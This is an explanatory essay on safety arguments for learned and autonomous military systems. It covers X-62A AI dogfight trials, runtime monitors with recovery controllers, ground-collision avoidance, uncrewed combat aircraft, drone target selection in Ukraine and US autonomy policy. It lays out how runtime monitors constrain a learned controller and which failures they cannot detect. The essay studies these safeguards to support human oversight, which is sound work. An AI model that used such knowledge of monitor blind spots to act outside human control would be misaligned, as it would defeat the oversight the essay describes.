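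A learned controller is a neural network, so engineers cannot trace any part of it to a requirement such as "do not hit the ground". It may also have learned something that is true only in the simulator. If the simulator gives the aircraft 5% too much lift at low speed, for example, the controller might learn a turn so tight that it would stall a real aircraft. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, as its testers had expected.

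The real aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers could swap the software flying it within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and pilots sometimes tested controllers from two programmes within hours of each other. The X-62A flew a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, less than a year after the teams installed the first learned controllers. The base reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

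By the zero-failure formula, 21 flights without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of such a failure is below about 13% per flight. Even that assumes that all 21 flights tested the same software, which they did not. The safety argument therefore had to rest on something other than the flight record.

### What made the flights acceptable

The teams tested each controller on the ground first. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, describes a sequence of three steps before live flight: software-in-the-loop simulation, in which everything is simulated; hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real hardware runs the software while a simulator supplies the flight; and constructive modelling, which adds computer-generated aircraft and events. The steps find different faults. A controller that steers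 left when it should steer right will fail in software-in-the-loop simulation, but one that responds in 50 milliseconds on a developer's machine and 200 on the aircraft's own computer will fail only when tested on the real hardware.

The testers made the encounters in the air harder in stages. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that they began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Both sides had to follow training rules for mock combat, which set a minimum height and a minimum distance between aircraft. The crewed F-16 was therefore a cooperative opponent, and its pilot would also turn away if the two aircraft came too close.

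The X-62A also has a system of "safety trips", which monitors over 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe operating range. If the aircraft breaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the ordinary flight computer and the pilot. The Air Current reports that engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when the aircraft received new computers in 2022. The Air Force could therefore rely on two decades of experience with the trips while the experimental software changed from flight to flight.

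DARPA announced in April 2024 that the pilots aboard had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but an assessor would also need to know how often the automatic trips intervened, because pilots might not need to switch off even a controller that caused a trip on every flight.

The pilots were a better safeguard against some failures than others. If the controller slowly descended towards the minimum height, a pilot had time to notice and take over, but at close range there was almost no time. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and a pilot who needed one second to recognise a wrong turn and another to take over would be too late. Safety at close range must have come mostly from the planned separation and the cooperative opponent. However, a pilot who can look out of the window has a source of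 information that doesn't depend on the aircraft's sensors, which the Patriot crews lacked.

The U.S. Air Force reported that Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024. His flight showed confidence in the aircraft but added almost nothing to the evidence for its safety. The conditions were also much simpler than those of war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. The controller chose its own manoeuvres, but the testers set the place, the opponent, the rules and the end of each fight in advance.

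### The argument behind a runtime monitor

The safety trips are a kind of runtime monitor. The full argument is that a monitor can keep an aircraft safe whatever the learned controller does. It has four parts.

Engineers first define a safe set, which contains every aircraft state they consider acceptable. A state includes at least the aircraft's position, speed and direction. If the goal is to avoid hitting the ground, the safe set might be every state in which the aircraft is above the terrain.

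The engineers also need a recovery controller, a simple program that they can verify and that always does the same thing, such as rolling the wings level and pulling up. It can't rescue the aircraft from every state in the safe set. A jet 100 metres up in a vertical dive is still above the terrain, but no controller could save it. They therefore work out a smaller, recoverable set, the states from which the recovery controller could take over immediately and keep the aircraft in the safe set.

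The third part predicts where the aircraft could be at the monitor's next check. The last part, the switching rule, lets the learned controller continue only if every state the aircraft could reach by then is recoverable. Otherwise the recovery controller takes over.

If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, it never leaves the safe set. When the learned controller continues after a check, the aircraft will still be recoverable at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. When the recovery controller takes over, it does so from a recoverable state and keeps the aircraft safe. The argument does not depend on how the learned controller makes decisions and would hold even if its commands were random, so engineers can verify a small program instead of a large network.

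In a simple model, an aircraft that flies at speed V in a dive of angle γ needs this much height to recover:

height needed = V sin γ × t + V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)) + margin

Here t is the delay before the pull-up begins, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the strength of the pull-up in multiples of g. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost while the path curves back to level. At 200 m/s, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, a 5 g pull-up and a margin of 50 metres for errors in the map and navigation, the aircraft needs about 118 metres of height in a 10-degree dive, 337 in a 30-degree dive and 820 in a 60-degree dive. A system that used a single minimum height would therefore interrupt shallow dives too early or steep ones too late.

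The monitor also has to allow for the worst the learned controller could do before the next check. With ten checks a second, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive falls 10 metres between them. If the controller could steepen the dive to 32 degrees in that time, the aircraft would need 364 metres to recover at the next check. The monitor must therefore take over at about 375 metres, 38 metres above the height from which the aircraft could still recover from the 30-degree dive.

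A complete switching rule also specifies when the learned controller regains control. If it regains control as soon as the recovery ends, it may dive again and trigger another recovery. To prevent this, the engineers might require the aircraft to climb to 600 metres with its wings level before the switch back.

The proof applies only if the aircraft responds as the model predicts, the sensors and the map are accurate to within the margin, and no other program interferes with the recovery.

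### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects human pilots. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force developed it, and it entered service on American F-16s in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

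Its designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because an unnecessary pull-up in close formation could cause one, and pilots who often have to fight the system during low flying will switch it off. Suppose one version would prevent 95% of crashes into the ground, but gives so many false alarms that pilots switch it off for half of their flying. It would then prevent fewer than 48% of the crashes. A version that intervenes later and would prevent only 85%, but that pilots always leave on, would save far more lives.

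In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a supersonic dive. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Each rescue is strong evidence as an individual case, since an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have died, but together they are weaker statistical evidence of reliability. Ten rescues in a row without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails no more than about 1 time in 4 when needed. The case for its reliability must therefore rest mostly on analysis and deliberate tests.

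A learned controller might also need the monitor to recover the aircraft far more often than a trained pilot would. Suppose the recovery fails 1 time in 100. If a pilot needs it once in 50,000 flight hours, failed recoveries cause one crash every 5 million hours. If an immature controller needs it once in 10 hours, they cause one crash every 1,000 hours, which is 5,000 times as often with the same monitor. A safety case that relies on the monitor therefore also has to limit how often the learned controller triggers it.

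### What a monitor cannot check

A simple monitor needs something it can measure, a boundary, and an action that is safe once the aircraft reaches the boundary. Some rules of air combat provide all three, but others provide none:

| Rule | What the monitor must know | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above the minimum height | Own position and speed, and the terrain | Roll upright and climb |
| Stay in the exercise area | Own position and a map | Turn back |
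| Stay 500 metres from other aircraft | Positions and speeds of all of them | Turn away, if there is room |
| Do not leave the crewed fighter exposed | The enemy's plans and the commander's priorities | Nothing that is always safe |

The third rule is already much harder than the first two, because other aircraft move. A pull-up that avoids the ground could put the aircraft in the path of another above it. If engineers divide height, speed and dive angle into 50 values each, they have 125,000 combinations to consider. Adding the position and velocity of one other aircraft in three dimensions raises that to about 2,000 trillion. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense's testers, similarly describes it as a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

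For the last rule, suppose an uncrewed aircraft is escorting a crewed fighter when it detects two contacts to the south and chases them. The contacts are decoys, and an enemy attacks the fighter from the north. The escort has stayed above the minimum height, inside its area and clear of other aircraft, so no monitor intervenes. To detect the mistake, a monitor would have to infer the enemy's intent, and a program that can do this would be about as complex as the learned controller and no easier to verify.

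Engineers could instead make the escort stay within 30 km of the fighter. This would have prevented the chase, but it would also stop the escort from following a real threat at 35 km. There is also no obviously safe recovery action, because returning to the fighter, circling and going home could each be the worst choice in some battle.

The safety case for a test range can leave out most tactical judgement because a poor decision there only loses a mock fight, whereas in war it might get the fighter's pilot killed. Testing can't easily fill this gap because, according to the guidebook, data on how adversaries would really behave are unavailable, and adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers.

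DARPA had already launched another programme, Assured Autonomy, to find ways of assuring systems that learn. Shephard Media's *Assured Autonomy programme launched* explains why the agency doubted the value of comparing such systems with human-controlled ones, which is also the usual test for uncrewed ships. The comparison takes too many trials to be practical, and a system that kept learning would change during them.

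Assured Autonomy aimed to develop tools that produce evidence, from the design stage onwards, that a system meets explicit functional and safety goals. The assurance would change as the system did. This approach suits goals that engineers can state exactly, such as staying above the ground. They can't produce the same kind of evidence that a system uses good tactics until someone specifies what those are in each situation.

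### Fighters with nobody aboard

The X-62A had a pilot on board who could take over when a safety trip disconnected the learned software, but a Collaborative Combat Aircraft has no one on board. The Air Force wants these uncrewed jets to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. General Atomics first flew its version, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October.

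Both companies describe their aircraft as semi-autonomous. Anduril told Janes that, for the YFQ-44A's first flight, this meant nobody flew the aircraft with a stick and throttle. An operator pressed a button to launch it and then supervised, on the loop, while it followed a mission plan, controlled its own throttle and landed. The aircraft was under less human control than the X-62A, but its mission was more fully known because its task was to fly a planned path and return. The flight therefore provided evidence about take-off, navigation and landing but very little about combat.

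Anduril also said it would never operate the YFQ-44A as a remotely piloted aircraft, according to European Security & Defence. If so, the safety case can rely on an operator to order the aircraft home, but not to take the controls and recover it from a spin.

A test a year later had a less fixed mission. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level instructions in flight, and its software worked out how to carry them out, including manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is closer to the intended use, but the supervising pilot must also fly a fighter. If the pilot checks the uncrewed aircraft for 5 seconds in every minute, and a fault becomes irreversible 10 seconds after it appears, the chance that the pilot looks in time is at most 1 in 4. To claim more credit for the pilot's supervision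 in its safety argument, a programme would have to provide an alarm and show that pilots respond to it in time during a fight.

### Keeping tactics away from the flight controls

The designers separate two kinds of software. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy is the "AI pilot", which turns a human's general instructions into manoeuvres for the flight software to carry out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that two other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, were developing mission autonomy for the programme. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had validated a common architecture that lets their software work with both aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see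 progress across CCA efforts*.

The mission software might request a 9 g turn when the aircraft can safely make only a 6 g turn at its current weight. The flight software should limit the turn or reject the request. A faulty tactic could then cause the aircraft to lose a fight without overstressing its structure.

The guidebook recommends this kind of separation, called code isolation, partly because it reduces testing. Suppose developers release 20 updates a year and a full set of tests takes three weeks. Testing every update fully would take 60 weeks. If only two updates affect flight-critical code and the other 18 need two working days each, testing takes about 13 weeks. The reduced testing is justified only if the separation works, so testers have to show that no request from the mission software, however strange or badly timed, can make the flight software do something dangerous.

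The flight-critical software can also fail by itself. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a joint review with the Air Force found that the crash happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype.

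A wrong weight can cause a crash in several ways. In a hypothetical example, an autopilot uses a weight of 4,000 kg for an aircraft that weighs 5,000 kg. Stalling speed rises with the square root of weight, so an aircraft that stalls at 60 m/s at the lighter weight stalls at 67 m/s at the heavier one. If the autopilot climbs at 65 m/s, it calculates a margin of 5 m/s when the aircraft is already below its stalling speed. If the centre of gravity is farther back than the position the autopilot uses, the nose also responds more sharply to the tail, and a normal correction may be too strong.

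The same error could undermine a runtime monitor. If a recovery controller produced enough lift for a 5 g pull-up at 4,000 kg, the aircraft would achieve only 4 g at 5,000 kg. In the earlier 30-degree dive, it would lose another 45 metres of altitude, almost the entire 50-metre margin. The monitor needs to use either an independent estimate of the weight or the maximum possible weight.

The crash therefore weakens the assumption that the software beneath the learned tactics is the dependable part, but it is not evidence that the tactics are dangerous. The underlying software was also new, and it had to work before separating tactics from flight controls could help.

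Flights resumed about six weeks after the crash. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, described the crash as "failing forward", and the service said that its strategy was to accept risk in testing rather than in operations. This is reasonable when the aircraft flies over a desert with nobody aboard. However, the guidebook lists "fly-fix-fly" testing, in which engineers fix safety failures only after they occur, among the conditions that make safety harder to achieve. The review removed one known fault, but it would support a wider safety claim only if the engineers also looked for similar errors, such as other quantities that the autopilot calculates and nobody checks independently.

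In June the Air Force awarded production contracts to both manufacturers. The YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in July and the YFQ-42A in November, both at digital targets over California. A human authorised the July launch. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Firing at a digital target can test whether the aircraft can carry and launch a missile, but it provides little evidence about how the software would cope with an opponent trying to deceive it.

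### Responsibility moves to the designer, developer and tester

Human operators spend years learning to recognise and avoid danger. According to the guidebook, if a machine acts without them, much of the responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Somebody has to build the operators' knowledge into the design, and testers may have to start work before anyone understands all the hazards. In a survey at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems, participants identified safety as the most critical challenge.

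Suppose an F-22 pilot tells an uncrewed aircraft to look at a contact to the north, and on the way it passes dangerously close to an airliner. A human wingman would have been responsible for keeping clear. Here the pilot chose neither the route nor the minimum distance. The designers chose that distance, the developers wrote the software meant to maintain it, and the testers accepted the result.

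The guidebook does not settle who is responsible for the near miss. It states that it is not a directive and that organisational roles are outside its scope. Spayne and colleagues go further and propose that someone certify a weapon as "safe to operate itself safely". In either case, it would be unfair to hold testers responsible for conditions that commanders never told them about.

Task-based certification could make the division of responsibility clearer. Testers would approve the system for one task at a time, as instructors do with a trainee pilot. They might first approve an aircraft to fly between bases, then to keep formation with a fighter, and then to intercept a cooperative target by day. A commander who then sends it to intercept an enemy at night does so without supporting evidence and takes back some of the responsibility.

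The comparison with trainees has limits. An examiner who watches a pilot land safely in a light crosswind can assume some ability in a slightly stronger one, because human performance usually declines gradually. A neural network may fail suddenly after a small change in conditions, so its certificate has to state the tested conditions more precisely. Old certificates also may not apply after a software update, because a network retrained to intercept might lose the ability to land, which doesn't usually happen to pilots.

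The guidebook's other methods provide evidence for such certificates. Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, so a real jet can fight twenty simulated opponents without endangering anyone. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the system fail. Cognitive instrumentation records what the software perceived and why it chose an action, which helps testers distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. The guidebook also recommends a runtime monitor, and an assurance case to organise the evidence. Its example of an assurance case is a diagram from the Adelard templates.

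Testers can also plot failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. If an aircraft makes 8 serious errors in its first 100 flights, 4 in the second 100 and 2 in the third, they might expect 1 in the fourth. But the guidebook warns that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. If all 300 flights took place over the Mojave Desert against opponents who followed training rules, the prediction applies to the next 100 flights under those conditions, so a squadron that moves to the Pacific needs new evidence.

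## Drones that find and strike targets

By November 2026 the uncrewed American fighters had fired only at digital targets, but much smaller drones strike real ones in Ukraine every day. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so developers have added software that can complete an attack without the operator. A drone that steers itself into a tank that a person has chosen needs a different safety argument from one that searches for tanks itself, even if both fly the last kilometre without human control.

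### Three ways to share the choice of target

With terminal guidance, a person picks a target on a video feed, and software steers the drone into it if the link fails. In a bounded search, people choose a small area and one type of target, and the weapon attacks whatever it recognises as that type. In an open search, the weapon selects among several types of target over a wide area, perhaps for hours.

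All three can kill the wrong people in the same ways. The weapon may mistake one object for another or fly somewhere it should not. It may also hit its intended target after the situation has changed, for example after the soldiers in a vehicle have surrendered.

| Arrangement | Wrong target | Wrong place | Situation changes after the last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The person chooses, then the software has to keep track of that object | The person, who enables the software only away from friendly troops | Nobody, but for only a few seconds |
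| Bounded search | The software, helped by planners who know what else is in the area | Mission limits, if navigation works | Mission limits, mainly a short search time |
| Open search | The software | Mission limits, but they exclude little | The software, unless a working link lets a person stop it |

The last column depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. Suppose civilian vehicles drive into the target area at random times, twice an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives after the last human decision is about 1% for a drone that finishes its attack in 20 seconds, 15% for a weapon that searches for five minutes, and 86% for one that searches for an hour.

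### An operator who loses the signal

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) examines a hypothetical case of terminal guidance. An experienced operator has to stop a column of armoured personnel carriers. Her drone's software can track a vehicle and complete the attack, but it can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment and the drone has little processing power. She has used this kind of drone in the field only twice.

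The operator flies the drone over her own troops with the autonomous mode switched off. When the enemy vehicles come into view, the video is poor and the vehicles are raising dust that might confuse the software. Another operator has just lost his link while attacking by hand. She enables the autonomous mode, a teammate confirms that the vehicles are still far from friendly forces, and she confirms the target. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. The teammate, watching through a second aircraft high above, tells her that the vehicle has stopped.

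The operator's own troops are safe mainly because she keeps the autonomous mode off near them. She has to confirm both the mode and the target, which protects against a slip but not against confidently choosing the wrong vehicle. Designers could add a lock that keeps the mode off until the drone has crossed a set line on the map. If jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, the lock would need another way to locate the drone.

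Once the signal is lost, the operator can't abort the attack and doesn't know whether the drone is continuing or why it lost contact. The agency therefore calls for a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people set the rules and recovery actions before launch. It also asks whether a drone that loses sight of its target will look for the same vehicle or find another. If it finds another, it has switched from terminal guidance to an unplanned search.

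A time limit would make this much easier to argue for. If the drone flies at 20 m/s and destroys itself 30 seconds after losing the signal, it can't hit anything more than 600 metres from where it lost the signal. The operator can check that circle before she enables the mode. With a 5 m/s tailwind the radius grows to 750 metres, so the safety case should use the highest ground speed rather than the usual one.

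The drone in the story hits its target, but the operator had no estimate of how likely a hit was in dust, at that speed and from that distance. The agency wants operators to have such an estimate. It also warns that an operator whose drone hits friendly troops may feel lasting guilt for something she could not have stopped.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Most weapons in the war are less autonomous than public debate suggests. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, full autonomy remains rare, and developers mostly use autonomy to guide weapons on their final approach to a target, navigate through jamming and avoid collisions.

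In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are estimates from the field, not from a controlled comparison, and crews may keep the autonomously guided drones for easier targets. But a large improvement is plausible, since jamming disrupts drones most in the last seconds of an attack.

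A made-up example shows how such a gain could arise. Suppose 3 in 10 drones keep their link to the end, and operators steer half of those into the target, so 15% hit. With terminal guidance, the link has to last only until the operator confirms the target. If 9 in 10 drones get that far and the software completes 5 in 6 of those attacks, 75% hit. Another 10% still lose the link too early, and the last 15% miss because dust, poor light or an unexpected turn by the vehicle makes the software fail.

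Neither percentage measures safety, because both count the destruction of a wrong vehicle as a hit. If operators choose the wrong target in 1 of 50 attacks, they will choose it 20 times in 1,000 launches. That leads to 3 wrongful hits at a 15% hit rate and 15 at a 75% hit rate, because jamming had been preventing wrongful hits as well as correct ones. Correct hits also rise fivefold, so the number of wrongful hits for each enemy vehicle destroyed stays the same.

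How carefully people can review targets depends on how quickly the targets arrive. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate them before anyone attacks. The Cipher Brief's article warns that tired analysts may simply approve what the software offers. If 12,000 targets arrived evenly over a week, there would be one about every 50 seconds, and six analysts on duty could spend about five minutes on each. If an attack produced 600 targets in an hour, they would have only 36 seconds for each. The weekly total therefore doesn't show that people can't review targets properly, but a safety case that relies on their review would have to use the busiest hour.

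Even five minutes is little help if the analyst sees only the image that caused the software's error. Like the Patriot crews, the analyst needs a separate source of information to catch the error.

### Why Brimstone gained a laser

The RAF's Brimstone missile could search for targets two decades ago. The European company MBDA designed it for use against columns of armoured vehicles. A crew could fire it without keeping a sensor on the target, and the missile's own radar would look for returns like a tank's. The crew could set where it started searching, and it would destroy itself if it found nothing suitable.

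This was reasonable on the battlefield its designers had in mind, where an object that resembled a tank in the chosen area was very likely to be an enemy tank. The insurgents in Afghanistan had no tanks and used pickups and motorcycles, as their neighbours did. A radar that can distinguish a tank from a truck can't distinguish an insurgent's truck from a farmer's, and British rules of engagement required a person to identify the target.

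In 2008 MBDA therefore modified some of the missiles to follow a laser as well. Aircrew or a controller on the ground identified a vehicle and held the laser on it, and the missile homed in on the reflection. The claim that something resembling a tank is a target was false in the new context, although the radar search was no less reliable than before.

The laser mode also let the crew change their minds after launch. If a child ran towards the vehicle, they could move the laser to open ground and the missile would probably follow it. The operator in the European Defence Agency's case cannot do this after she loses her signal. But the laser needs a clear view until impact, and cloud or dust can block it. It also guides the missile to the target a person chose even if that choice was wrong.

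### The size of the search

During the Cold War, American designers built weapons that searched for targets by themselves, and restricted each to one class of target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes several. CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, civilian objects were unlikely to be at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The safety argument could rest almost entirely on where the mine was laid and what type of target it attacked.

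It was harder to limit where the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, from the early 1980s, might strike, because its target moved. If a ship can sail at 30 knots and the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the ship could be anywhere within about 14 km of its last known position, an area of about 600 km². If the flight takes half an hour, the area grows to about 2,400 km². The missile was never used in combat and is no longer in service.

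The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) would have hunted mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for objects that matched its library of approved targets. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, particularly as the area or duration of the search increased.

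A simple model supports their worry. If a weapon examines N harmless objects and wrongly accepts each with probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose there is one harmless vehicle of roughly the right size in every 2 km², and the software mistakes 1 in 200 of them for a launcher. A weapon that searches 10 km² would encounter 5 such vehicles and have about a 2.5% chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. With the same software, a weapon that searches 160 km² would encounter 80 and have about a 33% chance, if it examines all of them before it finds a real launcher.

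Limiting the area a drone searches reduces both the danger and the testing required, because the drone is likely to encounter fewer kinds of harmless vehicle. To claim with 95% confidence that the software wrongly accepts no more than 1 in 200 vehicles of a given kind, testers must show it 598 independent examples of that kind and find no errors. Testing would take 5,980 examples for ten kinds of harmless vehicle on an evacuated battlefield, and 59,800 for a hundred kinds across an inhabited province.

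The bound works only if the area is likely to contain a target. If the intelligence was wrong and no launcher is there, any strike is a mistake. A data link would let a person approve or reject each attack, but CNAS notes that for LOCAAS this would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. An enemy could jam the link, so the designers would have to decide whether the weapon should attack if it received no reply.

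### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), people directed the drone to the station and software then chose what to hit there. Commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to select targets visually. They believed the drone had aimed at propane tanks.

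If this is right, the drone searched only a very small area. The evidence about its software comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian investigators, so it is less certain than the deaths. The safety argument would be strange either way, because if the people who sent the drone wanted to destroy the station, it did what they intended, and a smaller search area or better target recognition would not have saved anyone.

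### Accidental harm and intended harm

The safety argument for a rocket or a surveillance aircraft can treat any injury as a failure, but the argument for an armed drone cannot, because a weapon injures people when it works as intended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Taken literally, this definition makes every armed drone unsafe, because a warhead is such a condition.

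The safety case for a weapon therefore needs a narrower top claim, such as that the drone will not cause harm except through an attack that somebody authorised. Engineers can divide this claim by hazard in the usual way. The warhead might explode while a soldier is attaching it, the drone might leave its area, or the software might switch from the chosen vehicle to another. Each would be an accident, even if the victim were an enemy whom nobody had decided to attack.

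Authorised harm needs a legal and moral argument. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to direct attacks at military targets, take precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a commander knowingly destroys an ammunition truck beside an occupied house and people inside die, the deaths result from the commander's decision, which may be lawful or unlawful, and a more reliable drone would not have prevented them.

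The two arguments also use different tests. British safety law compares the cost of another precaution with the risk it removes, whereas the rule on excessive harm compares civilian harm with military advantage. An owner who excused a faulty fuse by citing the target's military value would be applying the wrong test, because a cheap repair would remove the danger without reducing the military advantage.

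Many states also have to review new weapons before using them. The reviewers ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, usually based on its normal and expected use. Suppose they approve a bounded-search drone because its maker states that it mistakes no more than 1 in 200 harmless vehicles for a tank. They need someone to have measured that rate in the right light and terrain, and checked what happens when navigation fails. If the real rate is 1 in 20, the drone makes this mistake ten times as often as the maker's stated limit, even though the legal reasoning may have been sound.

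American policy separates legal duties from safety duties. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) lists the law of war and weapon system safety rules separately among the things that commanders and operators must follow. In September 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, and it also treats safety review and legal review as separate steps. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough time to read a test report, but not to produce one if it is missing.

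The memorandum also forbids repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids wasted effort if "use" is defined narrowly. A drone that passed a review for shooting down other drones over a desert range still needs a separate review for doing so over a town, where falling debris could hit people.

The Pentagon and its suppliers also disagree over whether lawfulness should be the only limit on how it uses their AI models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which companies must let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Regardless of who should set such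 limits, a use can be lawful even if the supplier has not tested the model for it.

### The American rules

The Pentagon issued the main American policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and revised it in January 2023. The directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Its list of causes of such failures, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, is a useful start on a hazard list. It includes human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

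The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "semi-autonomous", which covers any system that leaves some decisions to a person.

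The directive also classes some highly independent weapons as semi-autonomous, the milder category. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles. The drone in the European Defence Agency's case would probably count as semi-autonomous too, although the agency describes it as fully autonomous. A single software setting that let the drone look for a different vehicle after losing the first would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive, and different rules would apply.

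A weapon's category affects how much scrutiny it receives. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons, which select targets themselves while a person monitors them and can intervene, are exempt if they defend crewed bases, crewed platforms, or deployed uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

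Exempt weapons must still pass legal review and realistic tests, including tests against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask an operator, which resembles entering a fallback state. The drone with a 30-second limit would meet this requirement more convincingly than one that kept searching.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person in the loop or on the loop, and CNAS points out that many readers mistake it for a ban on full autonomy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous are capable of full autonomy and are limited only by policy. A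 safety case for such a weapon can't claim that the weapon is unable to choose its own target, so it has to show that crews will obey the policy and that nobody can switch on the fully autonomous mode by accident.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but on 16 September *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. The questions his office published included how the update would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

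Other documents point towards less human control. A revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April without an announcement, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This describes current practice, but a safety argument for a weapon with a 20-year service life can't rely on that practice lasting.

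The precepts guide is more focused on engineering. It sets out 36 recommendations, called precepts, with 9 on running the programme, 12 on operation and 15 on design. A programme that departs from a precept should record why and get approval from the official with authority to accept the risk. The guide does not override Directive 3000.09 or prescribe solutions.

It also distinguishes the "command entity", who is always a person with authority over the system, from the "control entity", which can be a person or software. A control entity can pass control to another, so software might hand a drone to other software. The safety case has to show that the person in command can still find out which control entity is flying the drone and take back control. If the drone is out of radio contact, that person can do neither until the link returns.

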